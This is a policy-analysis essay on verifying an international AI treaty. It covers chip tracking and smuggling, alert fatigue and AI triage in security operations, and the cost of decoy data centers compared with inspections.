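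Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates of how many chips each owner bought, not on serial numbers. Locations have been harder to find, but coverage is improving quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalog of data centers covered 15% of the world's AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The catalog now covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States. The rest of the world's AI computing is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and relies on public information.

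Smuggled chips are the most serious gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and far too many chips for inspectors to rule out most suspicious buildings there simply by counting chips.

Trade records can reveal chip smuggling without showing inspectors which buildings the chips ended up in. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

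Investigators can narrow the search by comparing a company's chips with its buildings. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing 50,000 might have been awaiting installation, which can take months, so the difference justified an investigation but did not prove smuggling. In another case, American prosecutors alleged that a front company had bought far more servers than it could store or use, and had sent most of them to China.

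An empty shell has the opposite imbalance, with plenty of power and cooling but no chips on record. An honest project that is behind schedule looks the same, so inspectors cannot use chip records to tell a decoy from a delayed data center. Inspectors looking for hidden chips do not need to tell them apart, since both buildings belong near the bottom of their list. But they should not remove either one, because a building full of smuggled chips might have no chip records either.

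Records from other suppliers could help with such cases. Baker and colleagues note that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, and suggest using suppliers' documents to find hidden data centers. Orders for cooling equipment would not expose a decoy with real chillers, but orders for networking equipment might, because an AI cluster needs large amounts of high-speed networking equipment and an empty building does not.

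Chip records should become more useful as a treaty ages. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of past sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. If the treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory onward, hidden sites could use only chips that were already missing when the treaty began. Those chips would gradually wear out, and each cluster inspectors found would leave fewer to fill the remaining suspicious buildings.

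## Alert fatigue and deliberate flooding of detection systems

Most alarms would be false even without decoys, so treaty analysts would spend most of their time on innocent buildings. In laboratory experiments, people who seldom see a real target miss a larger share of those that appear. The evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. Computer security teams leave a large share of their alerts uninvestigated. They increasingly use AI to sort them, which saves a lot of work but can discard alerts about real attacks.

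### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes it as very robust and notes that it also appears when people look for a letter T among Ls.

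People might miss rare targets because they get worse at recognizing them, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of targets that people report, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of target-free images in which they report one anyway. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

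sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity measures how well people tell targets from everything else. A higher criterion means they are more reluctant to report anything.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller. Professional screeners showed about the same shift as novices.

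The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, keeping cancer prevalence at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%). By the formulas above, the radiologists' criterion was higher in the clinic (0.16 against −0.28), but their sensitivity was also lower (1.37 against 1.79). The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides prevalence, so some of the extra misses may have had other causes.

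Analysts may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. One hidden site among 1,000 buildings has a prevalence of 0.1%. However, the players were looking for dozens of different things at once, so the result applies best to unusual violations that analysts are not expecting, such as chips in a disused mine.

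An analyst scanning satellite images for large cooling units would find more of them in a country with a hundred decoys, and would probably become more willing to report them. The harm from the prevalence effect would come at the next step, when someone judges which of the reported buildings is real.

Inspections could make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Analysts would learn the same thing from an inspection of a decoy, but only days or weeks after their judgment, and summaries given at the end of a block of images had no clear effect in the one publication that tested them.

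Some studies do not find the effect, and others suggest that it is not hard to remove. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that such misses can be readily reduced. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses to lapses of attention. These results are encouraging for treaty analysts, who could look at the same image again a week later or ask a colleague to check it, whereas a baggage screener has a queue and only a few seconds for each bag.

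Most remedies have worked poorly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Fifty volunteers saw known targets scattered through the task, and another 52 saw a single burst of frequent targets. Both groups found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms, but in a later experiment scattered targets helped largely with real targets that resembled them. Many countries already require airports to project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. A treaty body could similarly insert images of known data centers into its analysts' work, as long as it included small and unusual ones.

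### Do people stop believing tornado warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have plenty of data on what happens when most warnings are wrong. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas that differed in the share of warnings that were false alarms. They estimated that when this share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal.

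*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports on surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a county nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The earlier studies it reviews had mixed results. One found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, while another found that reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings.

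The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which depend on how people in a tornado's path behaved. Surveys ask the general population what they did or would do. If only one household in fifty stopped taking shelter, a survey might not detect the change, but deaths could still rise. But areas with many false alarms may also have differed in ways that the casualty study did not control for.

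The surveys also covered little variation in false alarm rates. False alarms made up about 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county, and nearly a third of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. People's estimates of how often their local warnings were wrong were unrelated to the true figures, so most didn't know how unreliable the warnings were and had no reason to ignore them.

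Governments in a treaty would know which alarms were false, because every member of MIRI's Executive Council would hear the result of every inspection. False alarms would therefore probably affect them more than they affect residents of Alabama. The burden of responding matters too. A family loses half an hour by taking shelter, while Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 cost millions of dollars and made its leaders less willing to mobilize again. The burden of an inspection falls between the two, and is much closer to that of taking shelter if inspections are plentiful.

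American forecasters reduced false alarms by demanding more evidence before issuing a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice because their skill had not improved. An accuser embarrassed by decoys could protect its reputation the same way, by requesting inspections only when it is nearly certain. It would then miss more violations unless it also found better evidence.

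### What security teams do with too many alerts

Companies and governments run security operations centers, whose staff watch computer networks for attacks. A Ponemon Institute survey, described in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which staff investigated 37%. Seven people shared the work, so each would have investigated about 230 alerts a day. That leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift, so many of the investigations must have been cursory.

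Other surveys give different numbers. Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* puts the average at 960 alerts a day, with 40% uninvestigated. The company's newer survey of 250 professionals, covered in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), puts the uninvestigated share at 28%. In that survey, 60% of respondents said an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. Prophet Security sells software that investigates alerts, and so does Crogl, which paid for the Ponemon survey, so both had an interest in alarming results. But Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, published by the SANS Institute, a training organization, also says that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations.

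Daily alert totals vary so much partly because people count different things. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists and puts the median organization at only about 100 alerts a day. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a center where automatic filtering reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured alerts at a working security operations center instead of asking managers for estimates. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a suspicious pattern but had a legitimate explanation. Analysts would raise the same kind of alarm if they flagged a bank's computer center as a possible AI site. A better camera would not remove that alarm, because the detector has worked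 properly.

It is harder to establish whether overload makes analysts worse at their jobs or just leaves them short of time. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a study in which two groups trained on simulated alerts. In one group's training 52% of the alerts were real, and in the other's 12%. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. If the second group had only become more reluctant to report attacks, it would have raised fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer attacks. Its members seem instead to have learned less about what an attack looks like. Treaty analysts who saw nothing but decoys might have the same problem.

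Researchers have shown that an attacker can deliberately flood intrusion detectors with false alarms. Even accidental overload can do lasting damage, because analysts respond by silencing whole groups of alerts (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*).

These exceptions tend to become permanent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. The collection's maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. About 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only way of detecting a kind of attack. An exception is added to solve someone's immediate problem, and anyone who wants to remove it later has to know why it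 was there.

A treaty body could easily fall into the same habit. If five visits to cold-storage warehouses found nothing, its analysts might reasonably stop flagging such sites. If nobody ever reviewed that decision, a state that had noticed it could hide its AI chips in one of these warehouses. This may be a more realistic danger than exhausted analysts, because it needs only a handful of false alarms.

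### How well AI sorts alerts

Security teams have adopted AI quickly. In a 2026 SANS survey (Crowley, 2026), 79% of security centers used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

Tests of these tools give very different results. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates incidents. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared language models on two sets of alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding records. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the network of a very large technology company.

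| Test | AI system | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SIR-Bench* | investigating agent | 3% | 73% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, first set | GPT-5 | 4% | 100% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, second set | GPT-5 | 1 of 5 | 100% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | five common designs | 40–70% | at least 93% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | redesigned system | 3% | about 99% |
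| Canale | language model used alone as a filter | 31–44% | 90% |

*SIR-Bench* says that experienced human analysts working under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, in all six of their systems. The redesign still cut missed attacks from at least 40% to 3%, so the way they organized the work mattered a great deal. When a search returned no records, four of the five common designs treated that as evidence of innocence and dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. Asking a model to check its own answer made results worse, and in one design this step corrected 25 decisions but spoiled 132.

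In the redesigned system, one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. A treaty body should apply the same rule when it judges buildings that have no chip records.

Tests make these systems look more effective than they would be in practice, because the test data contain too few false alarms. Real attacks made up 60% of the cases in *SIR-Bench* and 18% of those in Tsegai and colleagues' test, compared with 0.01% at the center that Yang and colleagues measured. At that center, a filter that removed 99% of false alarms would still pass on about a hundred for every real attack.

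Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem for a treaty. Canale's complete system, which combined older detection methods with Google's Gemini 4, found 61% of attacks while raising about six false alarms a day. It found 17% of attacks when they were of types not used to tune it. *CORTEX* (2025) warns that purely statistical sorting can fail on new patterns and needs a large, well-maintained history. A new AI treaty would have no history of violations, and the first hidden data center might not resemble anything in the training data.

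Human review can also cause real attacks to be missed. In a mathematical model of human and AI sorting from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), having people check every alert cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection fell because the model assumes that analysts recognize only 90% of real attacks, which is close to the human range given in *SIR-Bench*.

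### From two minutes to a month per alarm

Human attention is still a limit in computer security, even with cheap AI. In Canale's simulation, the detection software cost less than $0.0003 per million events. But when the network grew tenfold and analysts could still tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found fell by half.

AI sorting could improve inspectors' odds in the earlier example of 1,000 large buildings, one hidden site and 100 decoys. Satellite analysts had 141 alarms, and twenty random visits gave inspectors a 13% chance of finding the site. Suppose software then removed 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed the real site 40% of the time, as in Canale's test. About 14 false alarms would be left, so inspectors could visit every remaining site, and their chance of success would rise to 54%. With the error rates of Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system,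 it would be 87%.

Those figures assume that the software can tell a decoy from the real site. Security software can search records of what a computer did, but a satellite image of a good decoy may contain nothing that gives it away. If the software ruled out only the ordinary innocent buildings and treated decoys the same as the real site, the chance of success would be about 18% with the first set of error rates and 20% with the second. Better AI would then make little difference without other evidence, such as chip records.

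A treaty body might also receive only a few dozen serious suspicions a year, while an average organization in the Ponemon survey receives about 1.6 million alerts. Seven analysts who each worked 220 days a year could spend a month of one person's time on each of fifty suspicions, or eleven days on each of 141. They would not have to skip alarms at that stage for lack of time, so the surveys of ignored alerts are weak evidence about how they would handle them.

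They are more relevant to the initial screening, when someone has to look at thousands of buildings and update the list as new ones go up. The prevalence effect applies there too, and AI could take over most of the work. But the Executive Council would still have to agree to each inspection, and inspectors would have only twenty visits. If software reduced a month of analysis to an hour, a requesting party would have a better chance of catching a twelve-day training run, but MIRI's draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. Faster screening could lengthen the Council's queue if every government's software produced its own list of suspect sites.

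With so few cases, a treaty body might go years without a confirmed violation and would not know whether its software was discarding real sites. Security centers, by contrast, see real attacks often enough to find out what their software misses. The treaty body could test its software on declared data centers, with their declared status hidden. If the software dismissed none of 100 such sites, its true miss rate for declared sites would probably be below 3%. The miss rate for hidden sites would be higher, because their owners try to disguise them.

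## What a dummy data center would cost compared with inspecting it

A dummy data center large enough to catch a satellite analyst's attention would probably cost at least forty times as much as inspecting it. A dummy computer room in an office building could cost less than the visit, but the building would look normal in satellite images. Nobody has published a price for either kind of decoy, so these are rough estimates based on construction prices for real data centers and the budgets of existing inspectorates. Costs are in US dollars, assuming $1.15 to the euro. Megawatts (MW) measure the power available to the computers, not to the whole site.

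### A data center without its chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large American AI data center at $44 million per MW. Computing hardware accounts for $30 million of that, and everything else for $14 million. A complete shell with no computers therefore costs about a third as much as a working site.

Other estimates of the shell's cost vary widely. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW for new sites in the United States and Canada. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives $14–16 million for the most demanding projects. According to Quartz (2026), sites for densely packed AI chips can cost $20 million per MW or more, compared with $10–12 million for standard ones. A decoy has no chips to cool, so its builder could probably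 pay the standard price.

Cushman & Wakefield also divides the cost of a new site into budget lines. Power infrastructure takes 21%, the building and sitework 17%, contingencies 16% and land 7%. That leaves 39% for cooling, interior work and everything else. Applying these shares to Epoch AI's $14 million per MW gives the following budgets:

| Budget line | 10 MW site | 100 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
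| Land and building | $34 million | $340 million |
| Power infrastructure | $29 million | $290 million |
| Cooling, interior work and other items | $55 million | $550 million |
| Contingencies | $22 million | $220 million |
| **Total without computers** | **$140 million** | **$1.4 billion** |
| Computing hardware, including chips | $300 million | $3 billion |

According to Epoch AI's current figures, a real 10 MW site could run about 8,000 H100-equivalents if it were as efficient as Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, or 12,000 if it matched Colossus 2 in Memphis. The budgets assume that cost is proportional to power, but small sites usually cost somewhat more per MW, so the 10 MW column may be a little low.

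A decoy could also be much cheaper than a working shell. Land and a bare building would cost $34 million at 10 MW, but without power and cooling equipment outside, the building would look like a warehouse. Pricing by floor area gives only about $21 million, since ten thousand H100s need 2,000 square meters and Quartz reports an average American price of $960 per square foot. This is probably too low for a convincing 10 MW site, because the average data center has much less power and cooling per square foot than such a site would. The top of Cushman & Wakefield's range gives $233 million. A reasonable range for the decoy is therefore $20–230 million at 10 MW, and ten times as much at 100 MW.

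Location changes these figures less than one might expect. McKinsey says power and cooling equipment costs less in China, without saying how much less. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes a breakdown by the investment firm Bernstein, which attributes about 4% of a data center's total cost to cooling, or roughly $18 million for a 10 MW site. Even if power and cooling equipment cost half as much in China as in the US, the complete shell would still cost nearly $120 million.

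Imitation equipment would save more, but it has no public price. Even if it cut the cost of a 10 MW shell by 90%, the decoy would cost $14 million.

### A room for sixteen chips

The per-megawatt figures aren't useful at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, because nobody would put up a new building for two servers. Sixteen H100s and their share of the server and cooling need about 16 kilowatts, so at $14 million per MW the shell would cost about $220,000. A state could instead rent a room, improve its wiring and install air conditioning and empty racks, at an assumed cost of $10,000 to $100,000. The chips themselves would cost about $500,000.

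From above, the room would look like any other office. Of the detection methods MIRI lists, only supplier audits and whistleblowers are likely to draw attention to a site this small. A state would therefore have to stage a suspicious purchase or a tip to attract inspectors, and the room would matter only once they arrived.

A false tip about an existing basement would cost almost nothing, because the state would not have to rent the room. A staged purchase costs more if the seller delivers the goods, though the state could use them elsewhere or resell them. Making the tip believable is harder. An informant whose first report leads to an empty basement will have trouble persuading anyone to act on a second, so the state would need a steady supply of new informants.

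### Idle buildings and resale value

A real shell can keep most of its resale value, so using one as a decoy can cost much less than building it. MSCI (2026), a financial data company, reports that nearly 35% of data center sales in 2025 were at $10–15 million per MW, about what a new shell costs to build. In 2024, more than a third were below $2.5 million per MW. A state might recover most of its money by selling its decoy in a market like that of 2025, but could lose most of it in a market like that of 2024.

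An empty building still costs its owner money because it ties up capital and wears out. Epoch AI converts a data center's construction cost into a yearly cost by multiplying it by 0.13. By that method, an idle 10 MW shell costs about $18 million a year and an idle 100 MW campus about $180 million. A government already planning to build data centers could create decoys at this price by delaying chip deliveries.

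Keeping a decoy idle costs more when electricity is scarce, because a company with a connected building could rent it out almost immediately. Area Development reports that vacancy in the main American markets is at historic lows and that a new grid connection commonly takes two to four years. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) notes that prices for land with and without power are diverging sharply, so a decoy without a grid connection would save money at first but sell for much less. These are American conditions, and a country that had built too many data centers would have more idle shells to spare.

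Equipment shortages also limit how quickly a state could build convincing decoys. CRE Daily reports delivery times of 68 to 113 weeks for a common type of transformer and 60 to 100 weeks for generators. A state that ordered equipment when the treaty took effect would wait more than a year for it, and any generator installed at a dummy site would be unavailable for a real data center.

The cheapest large decoy is one built for another purpose, such as a stalled commercial project that the government declines to explain. Like the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, it would arouse suspicion at almost no extra cost. But a state can't choose how many projects stall, or where, and analysts could investigate a stalled project through its creditors, contractors and building permits.

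### What an inspection costs

No inspectorate publishes a price for a challenge inspection. Dividing what existing bodies spend by the number of visits they make gives a rough substitute:

| Inspectorate | Spending | Visits | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2023 | $220 million | 3,136 | $70,000 |
| OPCW, planned for 2026 | $38 million | 210 | $180,000 |
| UNSCOM in Iraq, six months of 1997 | $52 million | about 870 | $60,000 |
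| Test-ban field exercise, 2014 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |

The nuclear figure comes from the IAEA's summary for 2023, when its safeguards department spent €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, between four and five per visit, so total spending averaged about $15,000 per day in the field. That money also paid for seals, satellite images and 1,376 cameras, so each visit itself cost less than $70,000. But most visits were to declared sites that the agency knew well, and a short-notice visit to an unfamiliar building would need more preparation. The cost has not changed much since. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, and the agency made more than 3,000 visits in 2024.

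OPCW (2025) budgets €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and plans 210 inspections of chemical plants and similar industrial sites, an average of about $180,000 per inspection. That figure is probably too high, because the budget also pays for other work, including checks on the destruction of chemical weapons. In 2027 the OPCW plans 241 industrial inspections for only slightly more money, which lowers the average to about $160,000.

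The cost of an inspection in Iraq depends heavily on what counts as one. UNSCOM had about $105 million a year, including borrowed staff and equipment, and made roughly 870 site inspections in six months of 1997. Each cost about $60,000, or $120,000 at today's prices. The Congressional Research Service instead counts almost 300 inspections at more than 1,000 facilities between 1991 and 1998, including those of the IAEA. If UNSCOM's resources stayed level over that period, each of these inspections cost about $2.7 million. Most of the difference arises because one large mission could visit many sites and resident inspectors returned to the same sites repeatedly. Visits to data centers would be more like the individual site inspections of 1997.

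In the 2014 test-ban exercise, a team spent five weeks in the Jordanian desert practicing the search for an underground nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) mentions 150 tonnes of equipment, more than 200 experts and four years of preparation. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) estimated the cost at $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments donated, and CTBTO's own total was about $10 million. This is an extreme upper limit for a data center inspection, because inspectors looking for computers would know which building to enter and would not have to drill for radioactive gas.

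AI specialists would add to the cost of an inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) says that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million. If each visit took two such engineers two weeks, including travel and the report, and they worked 44 weeks a year, they would add between $45,000 and $270,000 per visit. This estimate is on the high side, because a technician could tell whether a hall contained AI servers. Engineers would be needed mainly to work out what the servers had been doing.

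Inspecting an innocent data center also disrupts its work. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per MW a year to own and run, or about $230,000 a day for 10 MW. If a two-day visit slowed the computers by 10%, the owner would lose about $47,000 at a 10 MW site and $470,000 at a 100 MW campus. A complete shutdown would cost far more, but inspectors who only need to see the equipment could leave it running. A decoy has no work to disrupt, so this cost arises only when false alarms send inspectors to real businesses.

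### The cost ratio

Judging by IAEA and OPCW averages, a visit to a small room would cost $70,000 to $180,000 without specialist engineers. A visit to a 10 MW site with the engineers would cost about $120,000 to $450,000. A 100 MW campus, which may have several large halls, is assumed to need three times as many people and cost three times as much to inspect as the 10 MW site.

| | Room for 16 H100-equivalents | 10 MW site | 100 MW campus |
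|---|---|---|---|
| New decoy | $10,000–100,000 | $20–230 million | $200 million–2.3 billion |
| Real shell left idle for a year | not applicable | $18 million | $180 million |
| One inspection | $70,000–180,000 | $120,000–450,000 | $350,000–1.4 million |
| New decoy ÷ inspection | 0.06–1.4 | 44–1,900 | 140–6,600 |
| Idle year ÷ inspection | not applicable | 40–150 | 130–510 |

The ranges are wide because one end pairs the cheapest decoy with the most expensive inspection, and the other pairs the most expensive decoy with the cheapest inspection. With a $140 million shell and a $250,000 visit, a 10 MW decoy costs 560 times as much as its inspection. Even if inspecting a 10 MW site cost as much as the whole test-ban exercise, a year's delay to a real data center would still cost nearly twice as much.

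Two things could make a decoy more cost-effective for the state. Inspectors may return to the same building, because a hall that was empty in March could hold chips in June, and a decoy that drew one visit a year for five years would spread its construction cost over five inspections. Imitation equipment could also lower the price, but a 10 MW decoy would have to cost about 1/560 as much as a working shell to cost no more than a single $250,000 inspection.

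A small decoy room, by contrast, would cost less to build than to inspect. A $30,000 room would cost less than a third as much as a $110,000 visit, and a false tip about an ordinary basement would cost far less than the room. A state that wanted to make inspectors spend money would therefore choose small sites, as long as anyone believed the tips.

### Wooden rocket launchers

In war, decoys usually cost much less than the weapons they attract. Ukrainian officials said in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within weeks. Russian drone operators had spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The officials had a reason to publicize this success, but Russia did claim at the time to have hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent.

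Estimates of a Kalibr's price range from about $1 million to $6.5 million. The officials did not give a price for the wooden launchers, but Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company that makes dummy weapons, has said one of its fake howitzers costs under $1,000. If a wooden launcher cost ten times as much, each missile was worth at least a hundred launchers.

A 10 MW decoy reverses that ratio, partly because it has to withstand more scrutiny. A wooden launcher only has to fool a drone operator for a few minutes, whereas treaty analysts can study a building for months and compare it with electricity records. A Kalibr missile is also lost when it hits a decoy, while a team of inspectors that finds an empty hall can inspect another building the next week.

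A quota removes the second difference, because no amount of money can replace a visit wasted on an empty hall.

### What the last inspection is worth

The twenty visits a year allowed in MIRI's draft would cost about $2.4 million to $9 million at 10 MW sites. A treaty body with the IAEA's 2026 verification budget could pay for 440 to 1,600 such visits. Staffing need not be the limit either, since inspectors working at the pace the Arms Control Association reports for UNMOVIC in Iraq would finish twenty visits in about three days. A limit as low as twenty is not needed to save money and makes more sense as protection for governments that dislike having foreigners in their data centers.

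When a rule limits something more tightly than money does, its price says little about its value. Economists use the term *shadow price* for the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit. For inspections, the shadow price is roughly:

value of one more visit = increase in the chance of detection × value of finding the violation

In the earlier example of a hundred look-alikes, where inspectors choose sites at random and recognize the real one 90% of the time, each additional visit raises the chance of detection by 0.9 percentage points. A $250,000 visit is worth making if finding the hidden site is worth more than $28 million, about the cost of the computing hardware in a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A government that thought the cluster might help build a dangerous superintelligence would value finding it far more highly. If it valued finding the site at $10 billion, each additional visit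 would be worth $90 million, or 360 times its cost.

By the same calculation, a decoy that draws a visit away from a randomly chosen site costs the accuser $250,000 in expenses and $90 million in expected detection value. The $90 million depends almost entirely on the $10 billion figure, which nobody can estimate well. But even at $1 billion, the lost detection value would be 36 times the expense.

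The last inspection of the year can be worth even more, because in the version of Dresher's game with announced odds, it deters cheating as long as inspectors have not used it. If decoys exhaust the quota at the end of June, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have time for about fifteen banned training runs before January. An accuser therefore has a strong reason to save its final visit, even when a suspicious building seems to justify spending the $250,000.

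Exhausting the quota with twenty new 10 MW shells at $140 million each would cost a state $2.8 billion, more than six times the $440 million cost of a real 10 MW site that they might protect. The actual cost would be higher, since analysts would ignore some of the decoys and the state would have to build more. Leaving twenty real shells idle for a year would cost about $360 million, somewhat less than the hidden site. A major power could afford either option. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center alone to cost more than $100 billion when complete. For a smaller country, $2.8 billion might exceed its whole AI budget.

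Twenty small rooms would be far cheaper, at $200,000 to $2 million in total. Each could still use up as much of the inspection quota as a 100 MW campus, because the quota counts visits regardless of size. The draft's low threshold makes this easier, since a credible report of three undeclared servers describes a real violation. A state could therefore try to protect a site worth hundreds of millions of dollars with decoys that cost less than 1% as much.

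Accusing governments can guard against decoys by ranking their suspicions. A room with 16 H100-equivalents has less than 1% of the computing power of a 10 MW site, so a government with few visits left should save them for larger buildings unless the tip is very good. The state building the decoys would also need twenty separate stories that intelligence agencies believed and the Executive Council accepted as credible information, which would probably be much harder than paying for the rooms.

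## Whether staged suspicious activity would backfire

For a cheating state, the suspicion that decoys attract may be a bigger drawback than their price. Suspicion can lead to more satellite surveillance, sanctions or even an air strike, all of which a state with a hidden data center would normally want to avoid. The argument for staging suspicious activity is that suspicion spread over sixty buildings does the state less harm than suspicion focused on one.

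### Silence or noise

Which argument is right depends on how visible the real site already is. The earlier example assumed that it was among the twenty suspicious buildings. With twenty visits available, adding forty decoys cut the chance that inspectors would visit it from certainty to one in three. But decoys also attract attention from satellites and informants, which may expose a site that inspectors would not otherwise have suspected.

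Decoys backfire when they raise the chance that analysts list the real site by a larger factor than they lengthen the list. If analysts were 90% likely to list the site without decoys, the chance of an inspection would fall from 90% to 33%, even if the extra surveillance made them certain to list it. If they were only 5% likely to list it, and the decoys raised that to 30%, the chance of an inspection would double to 10%. A state hiding chips in a basement that analysts would probably miss should therefore not use decoys.

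This calculation counts only inspections. Suspicion can also change whether other states attack, and sometimes it makes an attack less likely.

### Who gains from being suspected

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can refuse weapons inspections and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The small power starts without advanced weapons and can invest in developing them, which succeeds with some probability. It then lets inspectors in or keeps them out. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so an inspection matters to both sides because of the information it would reveal.

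An attack always hurts the small power, but less if it has weapons to defend itself. The big power gains or loses from attacking by an amount the small power cannot observe, and it does worse if the small power is armed. Leaving an armed small power alone also harms the big power, and far more so if the small power's leader is a dangerous type who might share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell whether the leader is the dangerous type.

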